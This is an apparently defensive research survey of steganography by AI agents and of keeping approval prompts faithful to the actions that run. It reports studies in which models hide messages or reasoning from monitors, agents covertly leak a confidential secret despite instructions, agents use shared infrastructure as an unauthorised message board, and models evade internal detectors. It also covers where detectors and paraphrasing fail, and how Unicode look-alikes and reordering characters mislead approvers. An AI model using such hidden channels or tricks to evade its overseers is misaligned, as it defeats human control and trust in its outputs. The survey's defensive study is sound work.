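| Thanks | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.75) = −0.29 |
| Regards | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.25) = 0.50 |

The total is about 0.21 bits, so the scheme is ε-secure for any ε of at least 0.21. Cachin proves that a warden who never accuses an innocent sender must miss at least 2^−ε of the hidden messages, or 87% here. This warden would actually miss all of them, because innocent emails use both sign-offs.

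An approver learns very little from a single email. If one agent in 10,000 hides messages this way, seeing "Thanks" raises the chance that this agent does to about 1.5 in 10,000. But if the same agent signs off with "Thanks" in 75 emails out of 100, the odds that it is hiding something rise to about 48 to 1. Cachin shows more generally that a warden's chance of missing an imperfect scheme can shrink exponentially with the number of messages sent. A company that analyses months of its agents' emails might therefore find a pattern that none of its approvers could have seen.

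If ε is zero, reading more emails doesn't help the approver. The agent would write "Thanks" half the time whether or not it was hiding anything, so after a million emails the approver would still put the chance of a hidden message at one in 10,000. Innocent writing involves many unpredictable choices, and an agent can hide a message in them without changing how often each option comes up. A reader without the secret then sees only ordinary variation. Cachin calls such a scheme perfectly secure, and no amount of training would help an approver detect it from the text.

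The definition depends on what counts as an ordinary message. If prisoners normally exchanged strings of random characters, an encrypted letter could be perfectly secure, but as Cachin remarks, "no warden would allow" such letters. Approvers do allow random-looking data, because agents send access tokens and encrypted files during honest work.

### Wardens with limited computing power

Perfect security holds even against a warden with unlimited computing power. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) defines a weaker form of security, in which messages with and without hidden content may differ, as long as no one can tell them apart using a practical amount of computation.

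Hopper and colleagues proved that such schemes exist if and only if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers is probably an example, because computers can do it quickly but struggle to recover the primes from the product. No one has proved that one-way functions exist, but most modern encryption depends on them. A general method for exposing every such scheme would therefore mean that most modern encryption is breakable in principle.

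The proof requires cover messages varied enough that, for every next piece of the message, the most likely option has a probability below one half. An automatic reply with fixed wording doesn't meet this condition, while free text usually does if the pieces are long enough.

It also assumes that the sender can get as many independent samples as needed of what an innocent writer would say next. Hopper and colleagues call this the weakest point of their schemes in practice, because the innocent writer may be a human. Someone who has just written a sentence can't forget it and write another as if for the first time.

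### What language models change

A language model can easily produce fresh samples. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities. When an agent writes an email, P_cover is therefore a list of numbers that a computer can read rather than an unknown fact about human habits. *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (2026) describes language models as the best known way to approximate human communication.

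Before generative models, most research concerned photographs, for which no one had an accurate list of probabilities. *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), a survey of 25 years of work, reports that without such a list, a sender can avoid almost certain detection only by limiting the hidden content to an amount proportional to the square root of the number of images. Sending 100 times as many images therefore allows only ten times as much hidden content. According to *Hiding Information in Noise* (2015), a sender who knows the cover's probabilities can exceed this limit and hide an amount proportional to the length of the cover.

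*Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues, 2022) uses couplings to describe exactly which schemes are perfectly secure. A coupling links two random quantities without changing how either behaves on its own. For example, someone could toss two fair coins separately, or fix the second so that it always matches the first. A person who sees only the second coin sees a fair coin either way, but a person who knows the coins are linked can also tell how the first one landed.

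Schroeder de Witt and colleagues proved that a scheme is perfectly secure if and only if it links the encrypted message to the cover through a coupling. Among these schemes, those whose coupling has the lowest possible entropy carry the most information. The matched coins have a joint entropy of 1 bit, compared with 2 bits for the separate coins.

They also tested such a scheme with GPT-2, an early language model, and with models that generate speech and images. The measured relative entropy was no larger than the computer's rounding error. It was usually many orders of magnitude larger for three older methods. The researchers suggest that statistical detection may have little value when the sender knows the cover's probabilities.

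The result applies more directly to a program that controls a language model than to an agent, because an agent ordinarily can't set the random numbers that determine its next token. The surrounding software chooses them. A program that controls a model to hide messages may also be easier to find than the messages. When the University of Oxford announced the result, it warned that someone could still detect a steganography app on the user's phone. A company can similarly check what software its agents install and run.

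### How much a message can hide

Even a perfect scheme can't hide more than the cover has room for. If an agent could plausibly send eight different replies, a recipient can learn at most which of the eight it chose, and log₂ 8 = 3 bits. When some messages are likelier than others, entropy takes the place of the count:

I(M; S) ≤ H(S) = H(C)

M is the hidden message, S is the email that the agent sends, and C is the email it would have sent with nothing to hide. On average, the recipient can learn at most H(S) bits about M from the email, where H(S) is the email's entropy. Under perfect security, S and C have the same probability distribution and therefore the same entropy. The cover's capacity, which is the most it can hide, is therefore at most H(C).

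Applying this to English requires an estimate of its entropy. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured how well four models predict text. They suggest that the entropy of some kinds of writing may be less than half a bit per character once the reader has seen thousands of characters. If a text has half a bit of entropy per character and six characters per word, including the space, each word can hide up to 3 bits.

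| Length of email | Capacity at 3 bits per word | What would fit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 words | 12 bits | Which of 1,024 employees made a complaint (10 bits) |
| 27 words | 81 bits | `echo hello` (80 bits) |
| 40 words | 120 bits | Less than half of a 256-bit encryption key |
| 86 words | 258 bits | A whole 256-bit key |

The number of words needed to hide the key depends heavily on how many bits each word is assumed to carry. Words are harder to predict early in a text, so each can carry more. The key would fit into 43 words at 6 bits per word, but would need 256 words at 1 bit per word.

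These are upper limits, but a defender shouldn't expect much of a safety margin, because some schemes come close to them. *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* proves that its scheme's capacity approaches the average entropy per token. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) reports that the scheme in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) used about 100% of the available entropy in tests.

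The limit can also be used to check published figures. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues write that their scheme could hide 225 kilobytes in 30 seconds of synthetic speech. Their speech model has an entropy of 0.35 bits per sample and produces 24,000 samples a second, so the recording can hide at most 0.35 × 24,000 × 30 = 252,000 bits. But 225 kilobytes is 1.8 million bits, about seven times that limit, so they probably meant kilobits. Even 225 kilobits is enough to hide nearly 900 encryption keys, far more than a typical email could hide.

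The sender may be unable to use some of a cover's entropy. Anderson gives the example of a spy posing as a news agency, which has to report real events more or less truthfully, so only its choices about how to present them can carry a hidden message. Similarly, if 50 of the 120 bits in a 40-word email go to facts that the user told the agent to pass on, at most 70 bits remain for a hidden message.

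Random-looking bits added to a message can also carry hidden content. In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, Simmons considers messages that carry extra bits to prove who sent them. A sender can use some of these bits for hidden content instead, which weakens the proof. For example, a message with 32 such bits could use 10 for hidden content and keep 22 for the proof. Simmons also shows that detecting the hidden content can be as hard as breaking the cipher behind the proof.

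A company can limit how much an agent leaks through hidden messages without detecting any of them. If the agent must choose each reply from eight fixed options, it needs to send at least 86 replies to leak a 256-bit key through its choices. But a single reply can still leak a one-bit fact, such as whether a merger is going ahead. The restriction also doesn't block other channels. Hopper and colleagues point out that the timing of emails can carry information too.

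### How far the impossibility results reach

Most of these proofs assume that the sender and recipient already share a secret. Anderson showed that this isn't necessary if the sender knows the recipient's public key, although every possible recipient then has to try to decrypt every message. Backes and Cachin's *Public-Key Steganography with Active Attacks* extended the theory to adversaries who do more than read messages. The recipient still has to know the method. An agent that has never dealt with the recipient would have to get the method and any key from a source such as its training, its instructions or something it read during the session. An investigator can look for the method and key in the session's records even if the email reveals nothing.

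The proofs of perfect security also assume that the sender knows exactly what an ordinary message looks like. A scheme that perfectly imitates GPT-2 would be undetectable among GPT-2's own emails but would stand out among a law firm's. Cachin notes that what counts as ordinary also depends on outside events, including the local weather. A letter about sunshine would look odd in a week of rain. Anderson concludes that the danger for the prisoners is a warden who has a better model of ordinary letters than they do. An approver may have this advantage, for example if they know that the user asked for a two-line reply and the agent wrote a page.

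The defender often doesn't know what ordinary messages look like. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) describes a circular problem with the written reasoning of AI models. To learn what innocent reasoning looks like, researchers need examples they know to be innocent, but they have no way to identify such examples.

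Anwar and colleagues propose looking instead at what the recipient does with a message. They compare the recipient with a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the hiding method. Suppose both solve 50% of a set of problems unaided. After reading the message, the recipient solves 80% and the trusted model 55%. The message raised the recipient's score by 30 percentage points and the trusted model's by 5. The 25-point difference suggests that the message contained something only the recipient could read. This method can work even when the text is perfectly secure. But it requires watching the recipient act, so it suits laboratory tests better than an approver who has to decide before an email goes to a stranger.

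Most of the proofs also assume that the text arrives unaltered. An approver who can only accept or refuse a message leaves it intact, but a warden may also alter it. Anderson recounts how a wartime censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, in case the wording was a signal. The recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?", which suggests that it was.

Small changes like the censor's may not remove a hidden message. Hopper and colleagues proved that hidden messages can survive a warden who is allowed to make only limited changes. They also note that a warden who replaces every letter with a newly drawn one destroys any hidden message. Doing this to a real email would usually destroy its intended content too. Rewording the email while keeping its meaning does less damage, but it can't remove a signal in the meaning. If an agent proposes one of four days for a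 meeting, its choice can carry two hidden bits, and any faithful rewrite will keep them.

Schemes based on language models can be especially fragile. According to *STEALTH* (2026), several of them work only if the recipient's computer reproduces the sender's probabilities bit for bit. *STEALTH* proposes a scheme that tolerates small differences.

The theorems show that undetectable schemes can exist, but they are not evidence that any deployed model uses one. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026), models instructed to hide short messages sometimes used patterns simple enough for a fixed program to decode, so these schemes fell far short of perfect security.

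## What language models have been shown to hide

Researchers have used the word "steganography" for several different abilities, and tests of what language models can hide give different results depending on the ability. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) distinguish three of these abilities in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*.

| Ability | What the model does | What a monitor sees |
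|---|---|---|
| Hidden messaging | Puts a message it already has into a text for someone else | An ordinary text |
| Open cipher | Works through a problem in symbols of its own | A text that is plainly unreadable |
| Hidden reasoning | Works through one problem while appearing to write about another | An ordinary text |

Hidden messaging matters most to someone who approves emails. Hidden reasoning mainly affects monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. A monitor could miss a harmful plan if the written reasoning seemed to be about something else. An open cipher is easier to deal with because the monitor can at least detect that it can't read the text.

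### Hidden reasoning in NEST

Karpov (2026), in *NEST*, tested whether models could secretly solve arithmetic problems, equations and mazes while answering an unrelated question. The prompt told each model how to hide its working. Karpov chose problems that the model could solve if it wrote out its working openly but not if it had to answer at once. An attempt counted as a success only if it met four conditions:

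1. The hidden answer was right.
2. A monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, noticed nothing.
3. The model got the same problem wrong when it answered immediately.
4. The model also got it wrong after writing 400 full stops.

The fourth condition controls for some extra computation that a model can do while it produces meaningless text. If the full stops help as much as the hidden working, the model didn't need the working.

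Karpov ran this test on five models from Anthropic and OpenAI. No model had a success rate above 11% on any type of problem, and the rate was usually zero. With the full stops, Claude Opus 4.6 solved every problem that it solved with undetected hidden working, plus 128 others.

In a second test, which no longer required the models to reason, Karpov gave 34 models a sequence of numbers and asked them to hide it in an answer to a question such as whether to drink coffee before or after breakfast. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on short sequences.

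| Digits to hide | Numbers hidden correctly | Whole sequence correct |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 92% | 54% |
| 8 | 79% | 54% |
| 16 | 29% | 0% |

When the sequence was eight separate single digits, Claude Opus 4.5 hid all eight correctly every time, and the monitor caught about 1% of its single-digit messages. Average accuracy rose from 43% for Claude Opus 4 to 55% for Claude Opus 4.5. By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-5 series did worse than GPT-4.1. It also refused more often, so some low scores may reflect refusals rather than inability.

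Karpov concluded that developers did not yet need to monitor for hidden reasoning that someone elicits with a prompt, but should keep testing for it because models were getting better at hiding numbers. This conclusion is narrow because the reasoning test used one hiding method and one monitor, and Karpov didn't train any model to do better on it.

### Newer models and tasks with free choices

In July 2026, Schulz and colleagues ran similar tests on newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models had to keep track of a changing state, such as which of five cups hides a ball, while writing an ordinary answer to a chatbot user. None of the eight models tracked the state better with undetected hidden working than with no working. They typically hid the first few steps correctly and then did no better than chance. Schulz and colleagues think the models worked out those steps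 internally and only wrote down the results, which is hidden messaging.

GPT-5.5 succeeded on a different task, a knapsack problem, in which the model tries combinations of items to find the best one that fits in a bag. It hardly matters which combinations the model tries first, so it can use those choices to keep hidden notes. GPT-5.5 tracked a hidden state through 24 steps and gave the right final answer 92% of the time, compared with 46% without any working. The other eight models tested, including Claude Sonnet 5, failed.

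Karpov's conclusion therefore still held in these tests for ordinary prose, but not for every task. The exception matters for agents because records of their work are full of arbitrary choices such as variable names, as Schulz and colleagues point out.

Training makes hidden reasoning easier to produce. Schulz and colleagues trained six models on correct examples. Models that learned to hide reasoning in ordinary answers needed 2.4 to 20 times as much training for this as for hidden messaging, and in several combinations of model and task, the model never learned hidden reasoning. On the knapsack problem, a mid-sized model learned it in about 20 steps of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its better attempts. A larger model learned it even when the reward depended only on the final answer. That setup is closer to how companies train models, although the prompt still described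 the hiding method.

### Training that penalises certain words

In some experiments, no one tells the model to hide anything. Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, rewarded small models for solving a task and penalised them for using certain words in their working:

reward = task score − penalty for banned words

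In one task, the model had to track a coin through a series of flips. When the penalty covered "heads" and "tails", the model learned to use arbitrary letters instead. In a multiplication task, the researchers extended the list of banned symbols and words to about 70, and the model still found a substitute.

Skaf and colleagues then checked whether the model was using its new letters. They wrote the first line of the working themselves, always using the same letter, whatever had happened to the coin. Accuracy fell from 98% to about 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When they started the line but left out the letter, accuracy stayed at 98%, so the letters were carrying the information.

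In a third task, the penalty applied to the names of certain characters in short stories. The model began to disguise those names and also names it had never seen in training, so a penalty on a few words can teach a more general habit.

Whether this counts as steganography depends on the monitor. Skaf and colleagues used a program that searched for banned strings, and it missed the substitutes. A person would see odd letters where "heads" and "tails" should be and could probably work out what they meant. Karpov classes the behaviour as ciphered reasoning, which corresponds to the open cipher in the table above. In the coin experiment, the penalty produced a cipher in only one of three training runs.

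### Senders and readers of hidden messages

Most tests of hidden messaging ask one model to hide a word and another to find it. If the second model fails, it's unclear whether the first hid the word incorrectly or the second missed it. Tailor and colleagues distinguished these failures by also having a fixed program check each text for the message. They collected 7,200 texts from Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

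In 168 texts, the program found a message that the reading model had missed. It also recovered messages from 706 texts through patterns the instructions hadn't specified, and Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote 675 of those texts. The same patterns produced no matches in 1,500 texts paired with unrelated messages, so the recovered messages are unlikely to be coincidences.

Models also differed greatly in how well they recovered hidden messages. Given the same 158 texts, Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 one. Instructions on where to look raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 5 to 57 on a separate set of 72 texts. A model approver that finds nothing in an email may be bad at recovering hidden messages, or may need instructions on where to look.

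A model can also be confident but wrong about what a hidden message says. Tailor and colleagues edited 58 texts to change one letter of the hidden message. Gemini 3.5 Flash returned the new message four times and the old one 44 times, perhaps because the old one was a real word. When they replaced the whole message, it returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases. A model used to decode suspicious emails could make the same mistake, reporting a likely word instead of the actual message.

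All of these models were instructed to hide the message. In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested agents that were not. One agent, working for a security company, knew which of four network connections was malicious and had been told to keep this confidential. It wrote summaries of a public report for a customer's agent, which then chose a connection to block. Both agents learned whether the choice was right and scored a point if it was.

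After 60 rounds, pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol agents blocked the right connection 98.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The receiving agent had learned to associate the wording of the sender's summaries with particular connections. Without its memory of earlier rounds, it scored 26% on the same summaries. A monitor that read each summary separately approved all the final ones. An approver who reads one message at a time has much the same difficulty detecting the hidden information.

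The setting favoured the agents, because they dealt with the same partner many times, got feedback after each round and had to convey only two bits. Some models still failed. Communication worked in three of ten games with Claude Opus 5 as the sender, and stayed near chance with GPT-5.6 Luna. But agents that can run code and search the web have more options. Rippin, Marshall and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that the main remaining obstacle for such agents is agreeing on a method and key.

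### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues put a number on the comparison they propose between a message's recipient and a trusted model. They call the recipient the Receiver and the trusted model, which doesn't know the hiding method, the Sentinel. Each does a task with known answers, first without the text and then with it. I is the gain in a reader's score, and the steganographic gap is the Receiver's gain minus the Sentinel's:

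Δ = I_Receiver − I_Sentinel

Dividing by the Receiver's gain shows what share of the text's usefulness the Sentinel can't get at:

Δ / I_Receiver = 1 − I_Sentinel / I_Receiver

Anwar and colleagues trained a model to follow coin flips using four codewords. Reading the model's reasoning raised the model's own accuracy by 52 percentage points and raised the accuracy of a Sentinel that knew two of the codewords by 37 points. This Sentinel therefore missed 15 of the 52 points, or about 29% of the benefit. A Sentinel that knew none of the codewords missed 92%.

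In other experiments, the gap grew as the researchers enciphered more of the text shown to the Sentinel and shrank when the Sentinel had more time to reason. It stayed at or below zero when a model signalled its view of loan applicants through the tone of its summaries, because any capable reader could notice the tone.

The size of the gap also depends on the task. When the words of a text were enciphered but the numbers were left readable, the gap was near zero for solving the maths problem and large for noticing remarks about being tested, so an auditor who chose only the maths task would have missed the gap. A Receiver could also hide the gap by deliberately doing badly on the task, and a weak Sentinel could create one by failing to understand plain text.

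To use the method, testers must be able to give both readers the same text and observe their responses safely, and the hidden content must affect those responses soon enough to measure. A company could meet these conditions for messages between its own agents by running copies of the agents in isolation. But to choose the task, it would still have to guess what the agents might be hiding.

### How much evidence comes from ordinary use

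Almost all of this evidence comes from models that researchers instructed or trained to hide something. The agents studied by Dineen and colleagues are closer to ordinary use, because their instructions forbade disclosure while the scoring rewarded it. According to Schulz and colleagues, no one has yet observed hidden reasoning in a production model.

A few cases are ambiguous. Anwar and colleagues quote strangely worded reasoning from OpenAI's o3 and say it is unclear whether the wording is harmless or an attempt at a code. Dineen and colleagues mention a 2026 incident at OpenAI in which agents working on separate tasks used shared infrastructure as an unauthorised message board, but they don't say that the messages were disguised. Karpov cites a 2025 essay as documenting real attempts at hidden communication by AI systems, but gives no figures for how often they occur or succeed.

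Anthropic has tested its own models for encoded reasoning by having one model reword another's reasoning. Researchers then train one copy of a simpler model on the original and another copy on the reworded version. If the first copy does better, the original wording may have carried extra information. Karpov reports that a test of this kind on Claude 3.7 found no encoded reasoning. Anwar and colleagues object that rewording may leave a code intact, so both copies would learn it and the test would find no difference.

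The lack of reported cases is stronger evidence against hidden reasoning than against hidden messages. Models mostly fail to hide reasoning in ordinary prose, even when researchers ask them to. But they can already hide short messages, and no one would report a message hidden well enough to go unnoticed.

### Statistical tests and trained detectors

Statistical tests work best on careless schemes, and so do detectors trained on examples with and without hidden messages.

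*STEALTH* tested detectors on its own scheme and on one that was deliberately flawed. Detectors that saw only the text had little power even against the flawed scheme. One that also knew which model had produced the text scored up to 0.67, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector's failure to find anything is therefore weak evidence that a text contains no hidden content.

People don't seem to detect hidden messages in text any better than trained detectors do. In *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, trained detectors were right about half the time, no better than guessing, and three people who judged 250 texts with hidden messages and 250 without struggled to tell them apart.

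A company with access to the model's internal workings can inspect those instead. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) describes simple detectors that recovered secrets much more accurately from the final layers of models trained to leak them than from those of ordinary models. Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) found in *Now You (Still) See Me* that further training let such models evade these detectors, though more restricted test prompts exposed the models again.

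Detectors matter more when they are used to choose which texts to rewrite. In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) hid messages of one to four bits in the choice of synonyms and measured how many survived at different settings.

| When the system rewrites a text | Hidden messages stopped | Harmless texts rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 103 of 104 | 104 of 104 |
| When a sensitive detector flags it | 72 of 104 | 35 of 104 |
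| When a cautious detector flags it | 1 of 104 | 1 of 104 |

Suppose a company's agents send 10,000 emails and ten of them contain a message of this kind. At the rates in the table, the sensitive setting would stop about seven of the ten and rewrite about 3,360 harmless emails. The cautious setting would rewrite about 96 harmless emails and probably stop none of the ten.

Messages made of invisible characters were much easier to detect and remove. A simple scanner found all of them with no false alarms, and removing the characters left the visible text unchanged.

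### Paraphrasing and lost meaning

Rewriting everything avoids the need for a detector, but it doesn't remove every kind of signal. Anwar and colleagues trained models to hide one fact about a loan applicant in a summary, using six methods. Two relied on formatting, two on wording, and two on meaning, such as which facts the summary emphasised. They had a model paraphrase the summaries, either lightly or aggressively, and checked how often a reader who knew the method still reached the right decision. A reader could get about 70% right from the applicant's finances alone, so only scores well above that suggest the signal survived.

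| Where the signal was | Before | After light paraphrasing | After aggressive paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 100% | 96–100% | 61–74% |
| Wording | 100% | 50–84% | 38–52% |
| Meaning | 100% | 100% | 95–100% |

Aggressive paraphrasing largely removed the signals in formatting and wording, but it also damaged the text. A model that compared the summaries before and after aggressive paraphrasing flagged 16% as having lost or changed important content, compared with 3% after light paraphrasing. In one case, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses of $18,742. In another, $11,457 became "more than $11,000". Dimgba and Williams warn that a high automatic similarity score doesn't establish that the paraphrase kept every fact and instruction.

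Agents can also adapt to paraphrasing. Dineen and colleagues found that paraphrasing disrupted communication between agents that had learned without it. But when they paraphrased every message from the first round on, all three pairs they tested still learned to pass on the secret, presumably by relying on whatever the paraphrasing preserved.

### Commands, code and web addresses

These methods suit emails better than most other actions. The experiments on detectors and paraphrasing used prose, such as chatbot answers and loan summaries, so their results may not carry over to commands. A command as short as `echo hello` also provides little data for a statistical test, and what counts as normal varies between projects.

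Paraphrasing is poorly suited to agent actions because small changes can alter what they do. A person might accept "hi" in place of "hello", but changing `echo hello` to `echo hi` prints a different word, and another program may be waiting for the original one. Changing one character of a web address can lead to the wrong page or none. Many addresses contain long strings that identify a document or session. A tool can't reword such a string, and it often can't tell which parts the website needs.

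Code allows a safer kind of rewriting. A tool can apply a standard layout, remove comments, consistently rename variables that only the program uses, and then run the project's tests to check that nothing has broken. This would destroy messages hidden in those names, which Schulz and colleagues single out for scrutiny. It would also make the code harder for people to read, so a company might do it only to code that leaves its systems. Signals in the program's behaviour would survive, including any carried by the order of its steps when several orders would work.

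An agent may not need to hide anything in the payload. It can signal through the timing of its messages and its choice of tool actions, according to *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026). Rewriting every email would not remove those signals, but agents can make them harder to detect only by sending less information.

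## Showing the approver the action that will run

An approver can read a command carefully and still approve the wrong one if the text on the screen differs from the text the computer runs. This can happen without any secret key or hidden message. The main proposal for preventing this mismatch in agents is based on ideas from digital signatures and banking.

### Characters that look the same

Computers store text as numbers. Unicode, the standard that nearly all modern software uses, gives a number to each of more than 140,000 characters, and some characters with different numbers look identical. For example, the Latin letter "o" and the Cyrillic letter "о" look the same in most fonts. In the second row below, the last letter of the greeting is Cyrillic.

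| On the screen | Length | In base64 |
|---|---|---|
| `echo hello` | 10 bytes | `ZWNobyBoZWxsbw==` |
| `echo hellо` | 11 bytes | `ZWNobyBoZWxs0L4=` |

An approver comparing the two commands on the screen would see no difference. Their base64 versions do differ, but hardly anyone can read base64. Here the swap only makes the computer print a slightly different word, but in a web address it could lead to a different website.

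*Trojan Source* (Boucher and Anderson, 2023) covers look-alike characters, invisible characters, and characters that change the order of text on the screen. The last kind are invisible control characters that Unicode includes for mixing right-to-left languages, such as Hebrew and Arabic, with left-to-right ones. With them, a file can contain the letters a, b, c in that order while the screen shows c, b, a. A compiler reads the stored order, so a programmer and a compiler can read the same line differently. In one of the paper's examples, a short Python program appears to subtract 50 from a bank balance of 100, but the balance stays at 100 when the program runs.

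Boucher and Anderson built harmless demonstrations of reordered text in 12 programming languages, including Bash, which many agents use for shell commands. Only Solidity already had a defence against it, and that defence was incomplete. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) applies the result to agents and warns that a person answering an approval prompt may approve a command other than the one displayed.

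### How compilers, editors and code hosts responded

In July 2021, Boucher and Anderson began privately warning 19 software suppliers, and gave them 99 days before publishing. All 19 confirmed they had received the warning, and nine eventually committed to a fix.

| Software | Response |
|---|---|
| GitHub (code host) | Shows a warning and makes reordering characters visible |
| Bitbucket (code host) | Makes reordering characters visible |
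| GitLab (code host) and Visual Studio Code (editor) | Make reordering characters and possible look-alikes visible |
| Emacs (editor) | Highlights suspicious reordering |
| Rust compiler | Reports an error for reordering characters |
| GCC (compiler for C and other languages) | Warns about misuse by default |
| LLVM (another compiler project) | Added a check to a separate tool, to avoid slowing the compiler |
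| Java | No change, because its developers consider this a problem for editors |

Boucher and Anderson prefer a fix in compilers, which protects people whatever editor they use. For an agent's command, the client that displays the approval prompt is best placed to help, because it can make unusual characters visible before the command runs.

Reordering characters are so rare in code that flagging every suspicious one would hardly ever interrupt an approver, so it wouldn't matter much that most warnings were false. At Boucher and Anderson's request, GitHub searched more than a billion sets of code changes from 2021 for reordering characters that nothing later in the text switched off. It found 7,444, or about seven per million sets of changes, and 98.8% of these were false alarms, such as badly formed text in a right-to-left language.

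Look-alike characters are harder to deal with because ordinary Russian and Greek text is full of them. GitHub announced its first warning in *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021). In May 2025, GitHub (2025) added a broader warning about hidden text, noting that AI in particular may interpret such text differently from how it appears. Two weeks later, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, wrote in *Detecting malicious Unicode* (2025) that the new warning didn't help with look-alikes. GitHub told him it was working on a fix. According to heise online's *New attack scam on GitHub and Co*, Stenberg's example was a web address with one letter swapped, and a new automatic check can catch such swaps before anyone merges the code.

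In shell commands, a client could show every character outside the basic English set as a visible code. Most commands contain no such characters, so most prompts would look the same as before. The same rule would make an email in Russian unreadable, so for messages the client could flag only words that mix alphabets. Rust's compiler already gave a similar warning about mixed-alphabet names before Boucher and Anderson began disclosing their findings.

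### What you see is what you sign

A digital signature is a code that software computes from a document and the signer's secret key. Anyone can use the signer's public key to check that the document hasn't changed. The signature covers the document's stored bits, but the signer sees an image that a program draws from those bits. "What you see is what you sign" is the principle that the image should match the signed bits.

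Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, object that nobody ever sees the bits, so the principle can't be literally true. Suppose a contract contains a field that always displays today's date. The contract will show a different date next year, although its bits will be the same and the signature will still be valid. Lioy and colleagues therefore compare what two people see:

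F_S(doc) ≡ F_V(doc)

- doc is the stored document.
- F_S turns the document into what the signer sees.
- F_V turns it into what a person checking the signature sees.
- ≡ means that the two have the same meaning.

This has to hold for every later check, on any computer. The two pictures don't have to be identical, since a faxed order looks worse than the original but is still the same order. The contract with the changing date doesn't meet this requirement.

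An agent's action is text that a computer will act on, so the approver has to be able to tell from the approval prompt what the computer will do. This is easiest when a few facts capture everything that matters about the action, as with a bank payment.

### Payments tied to an amount and a payee

EU law applies the principle to many online payments. Under Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), a payment of €20 to a bookshop would work like this:

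1. The bank makes the customer aware of the amount, €20, and the payee, the bookshop.
2. The customer's approval generates a code that is specific to that amount and that payee.
3. The bank accepts the code only for that payment. If someone changes the amount or the payee, the code becomes invalid.

The bank must also protect the displayed information from tampering throughout the process. Otherwise, an intruder could show the customer one payee while the code approved a payment to another.

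The rule is practical because the facts a payer must see can be decided in advance. No two facts would be enough for every shell command. Even a payment approval can contain too much to check. When a customer approves a batch of payments, the code has to be specific to the total and to all the payees, and according to a question submitted to the European Banking Authority (EBA), one batch may contain thousands of account numbers. A person can check the total but is unlikely to read every number.

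Under the regulation, banks may also skip the approval code for online payments of up to €30, as long as these add up to no more than €100 or there are no more than five in a row since the last full check. They may also skip it for payees the customer has listed as trusted, but creating the list requires full approval. Both exemptions reduce the number of approvals. The first uses a running total, and a similar total could limit an agent's disclosures.

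### The Bybit theft and clear signing

On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) describes it as the largest cryptocurrency theft ever recorded. Bybit's wallet required at least three people to sign each transaction, and the attackers altered what those people saw. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) explains that the signers thought they were authorising routine transactions, when they were replacing the code that controlled the wallet with code that gave the attackers control. Bybit's chief executive said that all the signers saw the correct address on the screen, according to Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe’s transaction security*.

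Requiring several signatures helps when signers make independent mistakes. If three signers each independently missed a third of harmful transactions, all three would miss only one in 27. But Bybit's signers all used the same altered interface, so it could deceive all of them at once. A second approver for an agent's action adds much less protection if both people see the same misleading prompt.

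Trail of Bits also blames "blind signing". Many people keep their signing keys on a hardware wallet, a small device with its own screen. If the device can't interpret a transaction, it may show only a hash of its data. Even if the hash is correct, the signer can't tell from it where the money is going.

With clear signing, the device decodes the transaction and shows what it will do, such as which address will receive how much. *Bybit 1.5B Hack Postmortem* argues that this would have caught the theft if the signers had also had to confirm that the decoded transaction matched what they intended. To do that, they would have needed to know that a routine transfer shouldn't replace the wallet's code.

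### Weng's four conditions

Weng's *What You Approve Is What Executes* carries these ideas over to AI agents. Weng proposes a mediator, a program outside the agent that intercepts each important action before it runs. A system has what Weng calls Consent Integrity if it meets four conditions:

1. **Truthful rendering.** The mediator creates the prompt from the action itself and not from the agent's account of it.
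2. **Faithfulness.** The prompt shows the facts that matter for security, such as network destinations and irreversible deletions, even if the mediator has to decode the action to find them.
3. **Trusted path.** The prompt and the answer travel through a channel that the agent can't draw on, cover up or answer by itself.
4. **Binding.** The approval works only for the exact action that the approver saw.

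The first condition is necessary because summaries written by an agent can mislead, but it rules out some otherwise helpful displays. *AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026) introduces a tool of the same name that replaces terminal text with a web page showing a proposed command, an explanation, the affected files and the changes to each one. The user can approve some changes and send others back. This should be much easier to read than terminal output, but the agent submits the proposals that the page displays, so an approver would still need something else to confirm that they match what will run.

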